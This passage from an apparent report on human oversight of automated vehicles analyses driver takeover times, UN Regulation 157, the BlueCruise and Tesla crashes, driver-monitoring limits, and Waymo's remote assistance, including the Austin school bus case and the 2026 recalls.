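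Uber also made the car less dependent on the driver. It left Volvo's emergency braking on, ended the one-second suppression, and let the ADS brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

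Two-person crews were common elsewhere by 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, used two safety drivers. Pennsylvania's guidance of July 2018, which the Tempe crash influenced, called for a second person or extra driver training in tests above 25 mph. Applying under it was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied, and all used two people. Arizona suspended Uber's tests but did not change its rules. When the NTSB published its findings in November 2019, another company could still legally test in Arizona with one driver, as Uber had.

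## How quickly drivers take back control from a partly automated car

An attentive driver in Tempe would have had about 2.6 seconds to start braking. Many ordinary drivers now face similar limits because carmakers sell partly automated cars to the public. In 2025, more than two million Ford cars and trucks had all or part of BlueCruise, the company's hands-free driving system, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*.

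Drivers of these cars are on the loop, like Uber's safety drivers, but without their training. A few newer cars have level 3 systems, which request a takeover when they reach their limits. Most takeover experiments have studied drivers who receive such a request, although drivers using partial automation often get no warning.

### From the first touch to safe driving

To take over, a driver has to look up, put both hands on the wheel, work out what is happening, and steer or brake. Researchers differ on which point in this sequence counts as the end of the takeover. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found two common end points. Some researchers measure the time until the driver touches the controls, and others measure the time until the first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the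 steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

Liang and colleagues prefer to time the driver's first deliberate input rather than the first touch. The time to the first touch hardly changes between easy and difficult situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is partly a reflex, so it is a poor measure of whether the driver understands the situation.

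Even a deliberate input does not show that the driver is driving well, because a 2-degree turn of the steering wheel can begin either a careful lane change or a panicked swerve. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger. In several of the experiments they reviewed, drivers who had little time responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering hard.

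### What the experiments measured

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton studied 26 drivers in a simulator. While the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph, the drivers either monitored it or read a newspaper. The system asked them to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, with no hazard ahead. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 70 mph, the car would travel about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly and less consistently.

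The longest time was 25.7 seconds, but nobody had a reason to hurry, so that driver may have been able to take over sooner. The figure is more relevant to routine takeovers, such as those before a motorway exit. Eriksson warned that designers who copied a lead time of about 7 seconds from studies of emergencies could rush drivers into swerving or braking harshly when there was no danger.

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The table gives the average difference between conditions within the same study, which is better evidence of cause than a comparison between studies.

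| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
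| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. The effect of a longer time budget is probably partly voluntary, because drivers with more time use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position. Holding a device slows drivers because they have to put it down and move an arm back to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if they may have to take over urgently.

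The effect of practice suggests that the experiments underestimate takeover times on real roads. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant went through more than one condition, so many participants had practised, unlike a driver whose car requests a takeover for the first time in months.

Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. The mean may be this short more because of the drivers, who were probably trained test drivers watching for problems, than because the takeovers happened on real roads.

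### The slowest drivers

A time budget equal to the mean takeover time would be too short for a large share of drivers. Li, Blythe, Guo and Namdeo (2018), whose results Liang and colleagues list, measured young drivers who were reading when the request came. Their takeover times averaged 3.61 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, a budget of 3.61 seconds would be too short for 41% of takeovers, a budget of 7 seconds for 5%, and a budget of 10 seconds for 0.8%. At that rate, if a carmaker's customers made a million such takeovers a year, about 8,000 would take longer than 10 seconds.

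These percentages cover only the time to the first deliberate input, and the driver would need more time after that to avoid a hazard. The slowest real drivers are also slower than the experiments suggest, because a mean takeover time can't include someone who never responds, and few participants fall asleep or arrive drunk. Crashes depend on extreme cases rather than the mean, so Zhang and colleagues declined to derive a safe time budget from their data.

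Liang and colleagues propose a time budget with two parts, the driver's predicted takeover time and a buffer for the manoeuvre. In ten experiments that led to a recommended budget, the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the recommended budgets left a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. This total may well be too low. In eight of the ten experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the experiments did not establish where the benefit of extra time ends.

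A longer time budget also has a drawback, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore want the car to predict each driver's takeover time and adjust the budget to match. However, if the car wrongly predicts that a driver will be fast, it would give that driver the least time.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, a type of level 3 system. They drive the car on motorway-type roads, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes the regulation, which allows speeds of up to 130 km/h (81 mph). If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must follow this sequence:

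| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance travelled at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Requests a takeover and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts to slow down to a stop | 361 m |
| About 19 s at the earliest | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

The last row assumes that the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the limit that it should normally aim to stay within.

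The ten seconds are longer than nearly all the average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, and the driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. In the log-normal example, fewer than one takeover in 10,000 would take longer than 19 seconds. A car travelling at 70 mph would have stopped before the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took over.

Under the regulation, a request to take back control may come less than ten seconds before a hazard. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the car must make the request early enough to stop before reaching it. For an unexpected event, it makes the request as soon as it detects the event, and after a severe failure it may begin to stop immediately. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself, so it does not rely on the driver in the emergencies that leave the least time to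 react.

If the driver does not respond at all, the car must stop in the lowest-risk place it can reach. That may be its own lane, which could still be dangerous. The car may drive itself faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while coming to a stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

The car also checks whether the driver could respond to a request. If it has not detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and head movement, within the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car requests a takeover. A driver who falls asleep could therefore be unavailable for 45 seconds before the request and about 64 seconds before the car stops. This is tolerable only because the system is responsible for driving during that time.

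When the car requests a takeover, it must also switch off films and other entertainment on its built-in screens. That rule doesn't cover a phone in the driver's hand, which caused a much longer delay in the experiments.

### When no warning comes

The UN has separate rules for partial automation. A partly automated car may fail silently, meaning it neither deals with a hazard nor warns the driver about it. The driver then has to notice the problem as well as respond to it.

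Researchers have much less experimental evidence about drivers who take back control without a request. These drivers account for only 34 of the 520 average times that Zhang and colleagues collected. Within the same study, a request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster. Across studies, drivers who received no request had a shorter mean time (2.40 seconds, compared with 2.75), but the two groups of studies also differed in other ways, such as how urgent the situation was. Participants in an experiment also expect something to happen, unlike drivers on an ordinary trip.

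*Tunneled In* (2017) tested an abrupt loss of automation. Thirty participants played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself, until the automation failed 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a curve. The paper concluded that drivers doing such a task need more time to take over. An earlier experiment by Mok and colleagues, listed by Liang and colleagues, tested the same three intervals and recommended 5 seconds.

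### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* examines two silent failures on US highways in early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise switched on hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away in either crash.

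In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was probably looking at the navigation system. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that the driver had received two alerts to watch the road in the 30 seconds before the crash. The car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to the Honda either.

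Eight days later, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars and killed both of their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was drunk, using a phone and travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and hard braking, a car needs about 154 metres to stop from 72 mph, compared with 79 metres from 45 mph. The NTSB asked Ford to change BlueCruise so that it allows less speeding.

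Even an attentive driver might have struggled to avoid the stopped cars. A witness told the NTSB that the Honda in San Antonio had no tail lights or hazard lights on, though she changed lanes and avoided it. In Philadelphia, according to the NTSB, a driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers. These drivers show that a collision with the stopped cars could be avoided, but the second also shows that a driver can respond quickly and still crash.

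The NTSB blamed both crashes mainly on the drivers, and found that their overreliance on the automation had contributed. Ford pointed out that investigators had found no defects in BlueCruise. That is consistent with the NTSB's criticism, because a system can work as designed and still depend on a driver who isn't watching. The Wall Street Journal found that Ford knew about this risk. In confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019, researchers reported that some drivers stopped paying attention or failed to respond to warnings while testing the technology. Ford said it had improved the dashboard graphics and alerts before the launch.

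### Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

The largest investigation of partial automation concerned Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened the investigation in August 2021 after Teslas repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot may have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.

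In 59 of the crashes that NHTSA examined, the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds before the impact, and in 19 of those for at least 10 seconds. Both times are well above the mean takeover time in the experiments. Most of these drivers had enough time to react, so failure to watch the road explains the crashes better than slow reactions do. Taking over half a second faster would not help a driver who has not noticed the need to take over.

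In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars to update their software. The update made the attention alerts more prominent and could suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, after concluding that Tesla's checks on driver attention had been too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. It immediately opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars with the new software had also crashed. Owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse that part.

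Tesla also sells a more capable system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the driver must still watch at all times. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that NHTSA has upgraded an investigation of this system that covers 3.2 million cars. The agency opened the investigation after crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which the system had failed to alert drivers. If the cameras cannot detect a hazard in fog, the system may also fail to recognize that the driver needs to take over. A separate investigation covers 58 reported incidents in which Teslas broke traffic laws while using the system.

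In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, and the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The finding doesn't explain why he did so, but it shows that a person's power to intervene can also cause a crash. UN Regulation 157 limits this power in cars with lane-keeping systems. A driver may override the system's speed control by pressing the accelerator, but the system must still meet the regulation's other requirements, and a strong enough press triggers a takeover request.

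### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Ford told The Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, but the main problem is that drivers may not. Ford says customers have driven more than half a billion miles with the system. Since 2021, the company has reported 32 crashes in which the automation may have been on, three of them fatal.

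If both counts cover the same driving, this is 0.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.8. The usual rate on US interstates is within that range, so the figures can't show whether BlueCruise makes driving safer or more dangerous. The crash count may also be incomplete. Skores reports that no federal rule requires these systems to record data in a crash, and that manufacturers therefore often cannot report such crashes properly.

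The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, and its affiliate the Highway Loss Data Institute have made better comparisons. In 2024 they published studies of crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with different combinations of driver assistance. They found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that features such as automatic emergency braking already prevented. This doesn't mean that partial automation is harmful. Drivers may have used it for only a small part of their mileage, which would make any benefit or harm hard to detect.

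Emergency braking leaves the driver in control and acts only if the driver fails to. Partial automation reverses these roles, so the driver monitors the car, a job that Bainbridge argued people do badly.

### What a camera can and can't detect

Many cars check attention by measuring whether the driver's hands are turning the steering wheel slightly. This doesn't work for a hands-free system, and a driver can pass the check while looking at a phone. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes and head tests attention more directly. The evidence from Autopilot strongly supports using cameras, because many drivers had 5 seconds or more to respond but did not.

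BlueCruise already has such a camera, but according to Skores, the NTSB found that the monitoring in the two Fords missed glances away from the road. Some of this problem comes from the alert's threshold. If a camera gives an alert after a driver has looked away for 5 seconds, a car at 72 mph travels 161 metres in that time, slightly more than it needs to stop, including the driver's reaction time. A driver who repeatedly looks away for 4 seconds and back for 1 second would spend 80% of the time looking away without triggering the alert. A limit on the total time that a driver looks away would catch this pattern.

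Cameras also work less well in poor light or when something hides the eyes. In their table, Liang and colleagues classify the evidence that visual attention predicts takeover time as "emerging", the weakest of their three categories, although in their text they call it a consistently validated predictor that is ready for use. They give the same rating to measures of the driver's mental state, such as heart rate.

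A driver can also look at the road without taking anything in. The camera would register this driver as attentive, but they may be no better prepared to take over than someone who has just looked up from a phone. Liang and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers had a poor grasp of the situation even when they had 7 seconds to take over. An alert that brings the driver's eyes back to the road a second before a hazard would therefore restore only part of their readiness.

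Drivers also learn how to deal with alerts. In an IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and triggered almost 3,900 attention reminders over about 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel. After the first week, the reminders escalated to stronger warnings much less often. The drivers may simply have learned to silence the reminder before returning to what they were doing, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean they paid more attention. The sample was small, and the reminders depended on steering wheel input. A camera-based reminder is harder to silence with a nudge, though a quick glance may be enough.

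A better test of driver monitoring would compare how well drivers handle a silent failure soon after an alert with how well they handle one after watching the road continuously. If the two groups performed equally well, the alert would have restored readiness. Counting how often drivers look back at the road doesn't measure whether they are ready to take over.

US rules do not specify what a driver-monitoring camera must detect. In an April 2026 letter to NHTSA, the NTSB listed insufficient federal oversight of partial automation among the safety issues in the BlueCruise crashes. It also recommended performance standards and better detection of distraction, but it cannot impose them.

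A monitoring system could also slow the car if the driver ignores a warning, much as UN Regulation 157 requires of a level 3 car. From 70 mph, gentle braking at 1.5 metres per second squared stops a car in about 330 metres. If the car in San Antonio had begun braking at this rate about 11 seconds before the impact, it would have stopped short of the Honda, but it would then have been stationary in a traffic lane at night, as the Honda was.

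## Waymo's remote staff, who advise when the car asks

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over in an emergency. The company's remote staff answer requests from the cars but do not watch them drive, so the arrangement depends on the car detecting that it needs help and on the person giving the right answer.

### What happens during a request

In a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Waymo described how its cars request advice from remote staff. The automated driving system sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently proceed alone. Software assigns the request to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. The simplest requests are to check whether the car is empty or clean, while harder ones are to propose a path around an obstacle.

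While a request is pending, the automated driving system (ADS) keeps control of the car, which may drive on, slow down or wait. Waymo puts the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds", including transmission both ways and the agent's review. The ADS usually resolves the question before an answer arrives.

If the advice is still needed, the ADS checks it against what the sensors currently detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In a Waymo video from 2024, a remote assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross its path. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room. The assistant then proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so. Afterward, the assistant returns to a common pool to wait for a request from any other car. If the connection fails, the car itself looks for a place to pull over.

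The agent's influence depends on whether the car can continue without a reply. If the car has stopped and cannot resolve the question, the agent is in the loop and the answer determines what happens next. Waymo does not publish how often this happens.

One of Waymo's tools lets specially trained agents do more than advise. If a car has stopped on a fast road in the lane beside the shoulder, an agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, staff had used this tool only in training. An agent who uses it starts a movement directly, which is close to human-in-the-loop control, although Waymo maintains that it has no remote drivers.

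### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars. These figures work out to about 43 cars per agent, although Waymo told Markey that its operator-to-vehicle ratios were confidential.

The ratio does not measure workload, partly because it includes parked and charging cars. If the cars average 20 mph, the 4 million miles they drive each week take 200,000 hours. So about 1,200 cars are driving at a typical moment, or 17 per agent. Each request goes to whichever agent is free and certified for it, so no agent looks after 17 particular cars. The 70 also include an Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, police officers and towing.

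An agent's workload depends on how often cars send requests, a figure Waymo withholds as a trade secret. Seventy agents on duty at all times work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles the fleet drives. The table assumes each request takes an agent 30 seconds.

| Requests from the fleet | Requests per agent per hour | Share of the hour spent answering |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 miles | 0.3 | 0.3% |
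| One per 100 miles | 3.4 | 3% |
| One per 10 miles | 34 | 28% |
| One per 3 miles | 113 | 94% |

All four rates are compatible with the numbers Waymo has published, but the agent's job would be very different at each. At the rate in the first row, an agent waits about three hours between requests and may have trouble staying ready. At the rate in the last row, the agent has hardly any time to think, and any increase in requests creates a queue. Averages also don't show surges, such as the one during a power cut in San Francisco, when many cars requested help at once.

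Waymo says its cars now send materially fewer requests per mile than they used to, but it gives neither the old rate nor the new one. By November 2026 the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars. With the same 70 agents, that would be 64 cars per agent. If the request rate fell by a third over the same period, each agent would still have no more work than before.

### The school bus in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. A vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus anyway, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

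An empty Waymo coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three drivers then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

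The agent was in the loop for that decision, and the answer removed a safe default. The car was already stopped, as the law required, and had no passenger to delay, so waiting until the bus drove off would have caused little inconvenience. The NTSB has not reported what the car would have done if nobody had answered. It might have stayed where it was or reached the wrong answer by itself.

Waymo's check on unsafe advice did not prevent the error. The lane ahead was presumably clear, and the danger was that a child might step into it. To catch the mistake, the car needed to know whether the signals were active, which is what it had asked the agent. Koopman's traffic light example has the same problem.

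A car can still use its own estimate to judge such an answer. Suppose the ADS puts the probability that the signals are active at *p*, and agents answer this type of question wrongly at a rate *e*. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

*pe* / (*pe* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*))

If the car is 90% confident that the signals are active and agents are wrong 2% of the time, a "No" still leaves a 16% chance that they are active. That is far too high for driving past a bus that is picking up children. If the car's estimate is 50%, the chance falls to 2%. When an answer contradicts a confident estimate, the car should therefore ask a second question before it proceeds. If a second agent with the same error rate also answered "No", the 16% would fall to 0.4%, provided the two agents' mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes might be related, since both would see the same pictures.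 The NTSB has not reported how confident the car was, or how Waymo's software weighs an answer against its own estimate.

The agency also has not explained why the agent answered "No". Vehicles passed between the Waymo and the bus, so one may have hidden a stop arm. The agent may also have taken the passing traffic as a sign that drivers were free to go. The agent may have felt rushed, because Waymo measures its agents by handling time as well as correctness. The car had already stopped, so a quick answer had little value.

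About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, but this one worked in Michigan, so being overseas can't explain the answer. An ordinary network delay can't explain it either, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. A picture that had frozen several seconds earlier might explain it, but nothing published suggests that this happened.

The NTSB released these findings in March 2026 and called them preliminary. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

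### Software errors and a human error

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before that morning, and the known cause of the earlier incidents was a software fault, which Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The ADS has features that keep it from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other vehicles' movements, and afterwards it sometimes classified itself as blocking a stopped school bus and drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025, and filed the recall in December.

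The violations continued, and by mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop driving on school-day mornings and afternoons, and Koopman reports that Waymo had refused a similar request earlier. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The number of citations depends partly on whether buses carry enforcement cameras, which Koopman gives as the reason most reports came from Austin.

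The NTSB has described a remote agent's answer in only one of these incidents. If wrong answers contributed to others, an update to the driving software alone could not have prevented those incidents. An update could even increase such errors if it made cars stop correctly and then send staff more questions. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the new inquiry will examine what caused the incidents that occurred after the update, so it may show how many involved a remote agent.

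### Senator Markey's questions to seven companies

Senator Edward J. Markey began his investigation in February 2026, before the NTSB published its account of the Austin case. He sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) sets out five findings from their replies.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive remote help. The office argues that this hides how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo replied that the number of requests is a poor measure of its automated driving system, because cars send requests even when they could proceed alone and usually resolve them before staff respond. May Mobility warned that the companies' figures would not be comparable.

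Both objections apply to a simple count of requests. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would exclude requests that made no difference. Motional offered only a partial substitute, reporting that the share of its remote interactions concerning unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. This shows that its vehicles now need help with different things, but it doesn't show whether they need less help overall.

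Only Motional directly answered Markey's question about crashes and near misses involving remote assistance, and it reported none. However, its vehicles normally have a supervisor on board who could correct a bad remote suggestion before it led to a crash. Zoox pointed to its public crash reports, and Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential.

The second and third findings concern only Waymo, the one company of the seven with remote staff abroad. Those staff must have a Philippine driving licence but don't need a US one. The office argues that people who influence driving on US roads should have passed a US test. Waymo replied that it trains them in local road rules and recertifies all agents every six months. It also reserves the most complex tasks for agents in the United States.

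A licence requirement makes most sense for questions about rules, such as who may go first at a junction. The agent in the Austin case had a question of fact, whether a bus's signals were active, which does not require knowledge of Texas law. The office still asked whether this agent held a US licence. An agent in Michigan very probably did, since Waymo requires all agents to hold a licence and the office found that only overseas staff lacked US ones.

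### How much latency matters for advice

Latency differs widely between companies. The table gives the one-way figures that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published.

| Company | Usual latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US staff), 250 ms (overseas staff) | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to staff, 80 ms back | Not published |
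| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

The office considers these differences dangerous because a vehicle in trouble may need guidance within tenths of a second. It cites research that found a latency of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance. Six of the seven companies rely exclusively or almost exclusively on remote assistance. Tesla's staff can also drive its cars at low speed.

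Waymo argued that physical distance matters less than the network, noting that its two US centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. The office replied that overseas latency is still two thirds higher. Both are right, but the difference hardly affects the total waiting time. A message to the Philippines and back takes 0.5 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a US centre. If an agent needs 5 seconds to look and answer, the car receives overseas advice after 5.5 seconds instead of 5.3, about 4% later. At 35 mph, the car travels another 3 metres in the extra 0.2 seconds.

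A crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, shows why remote advice can't prevent a sudden collision at either latency. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school and ran into the road between two vehicles. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote agent in Novi then called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. If the car had requested advice when the girl appeared and waited 5 seconds for an answer, it would have travelled 38 metres at 17 mph, even without network delay.

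Latency did not determine the outcome in Austin either, because the stopped car could wait. Delay matters most when the surroundings change while a car waits for advice. For example, a gap in traffic that an agent sees may close before the suggestion arrives. The ADS can usually detect that change, so its check catches outdated information more reliably than a wrong answer about a bus's signals.

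Every company claimed that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice, and the office argued in its fifth finding that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The case disproves the claim in its broadest form, but not the narrower claim that the ADS will refuse to drive into something its sensors can detect.

Waymo also cited a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, whose auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres. They confirmed that the work followed the AVSC's guidance and was remote assistance, not remote driving. Waymo's summary of the audit covers training, cybersecurity and procedures but doesn't report how often staff gave wrong answers, which is the concern raised by the Austin case.

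### What the crash record includes

Waymo's strongest defence is its crash record. In its February letter, the company claimed that over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles, it had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. By November it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

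These are Waymo's own comparisons, and they measure the combined effect of the software, the sensors, the roads the company chooses and the remote staff. They don't isolate the staff's effect. The software alone might achieve an 85% reduction, with staff errors causing enough crashes to lower it to 82%, or only a 70% reduction, with staff preventing enough crashes to raise it to 82%.

To separate the two, Waymo would have to compare what happened after each answer with what the car would have done without it. It could do this in simulation, since it already trains agents by playing back recorded events. It could also measure how often agents are wrong by giving them old requests whose correct answers are known. Relying on crashes alone would be slow, because even a harmful answer seldom leads to one.

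The Austin case doesn't appear in the crash record because nobody hit anything. The same is true of most of the incidents that led to Waymo's recalls. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school bus signals. He did not publish the calculation, so the estimate is only a reason to collect better data. But a service could have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still break a particular rule more often than they do.

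### The 2026 recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo filed at least four recalls in 2026, all for situations in which its cars misjudged where or when they could drive.

| Filed | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| May | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Interim remedy on all cars |
| June | Entered closed freeway construction zones at speed | Software update |
| November | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | None yet, so freeway rides remain suspended |
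| November | Failed to stay stopped for an officer directing traffic | Software update |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Waymo suspended freeway rides in May and resumed them in the summer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9.

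Two of the November incidents led California to act. On November 5, three Waymos drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. In this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, police zigzag slowly across all lanes so that nobody can overtake them, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

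On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) quotes the company as saying the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

There is no public evidence that remote staff were involved in any of these events. The DMV and Waymo explained them without mentioning remote assistance, and the recall filings describe faults in the ADS. A remote agent could still have been involved, because a recall filing has to describe a defect in the equipment and might not mention a person's wrong answer. Waymo logs every interaction between agents and cars, so it could settle the question by publishing the logs for these incidents.

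The faults make a request for help unlikely in at least some cases. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers the June recall, that its cars had either failed to recognise a construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A car that does not recognise a construction zone has no reason to request help with it. In the second case the car may have detected the zone, but at 65 mph it would have travelled about 145 metres while waiting 5 seconds for an answer.

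The recall over officers' signals followed a crash on May 8, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did, but cross traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Here, too, the ADS apparently treated the situation as resolved. As in Austin, the car stopped correctly and then left a safe position, but no published account of this crash mentions an answer from remote staff.

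Koopman's warning about vehicles that drive on without detecting a problem applies here. A supervisor who had seen the first Waymo enter the closure near Burlingame might have diverted the other two, if the cars arrived far enough apart. Waymo's remote assistants could have helped only if a car had asked for help, and more assistants, faster connections or better answers would not have changed that.

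Waymo has kept testing on freeways, but with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). These specialists are on the loop, so if they are watching the road, they can brake for a closed lane that the car has failed to recognise.

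## Moving a robotaxi after it has stopped: Tesla and Cruise

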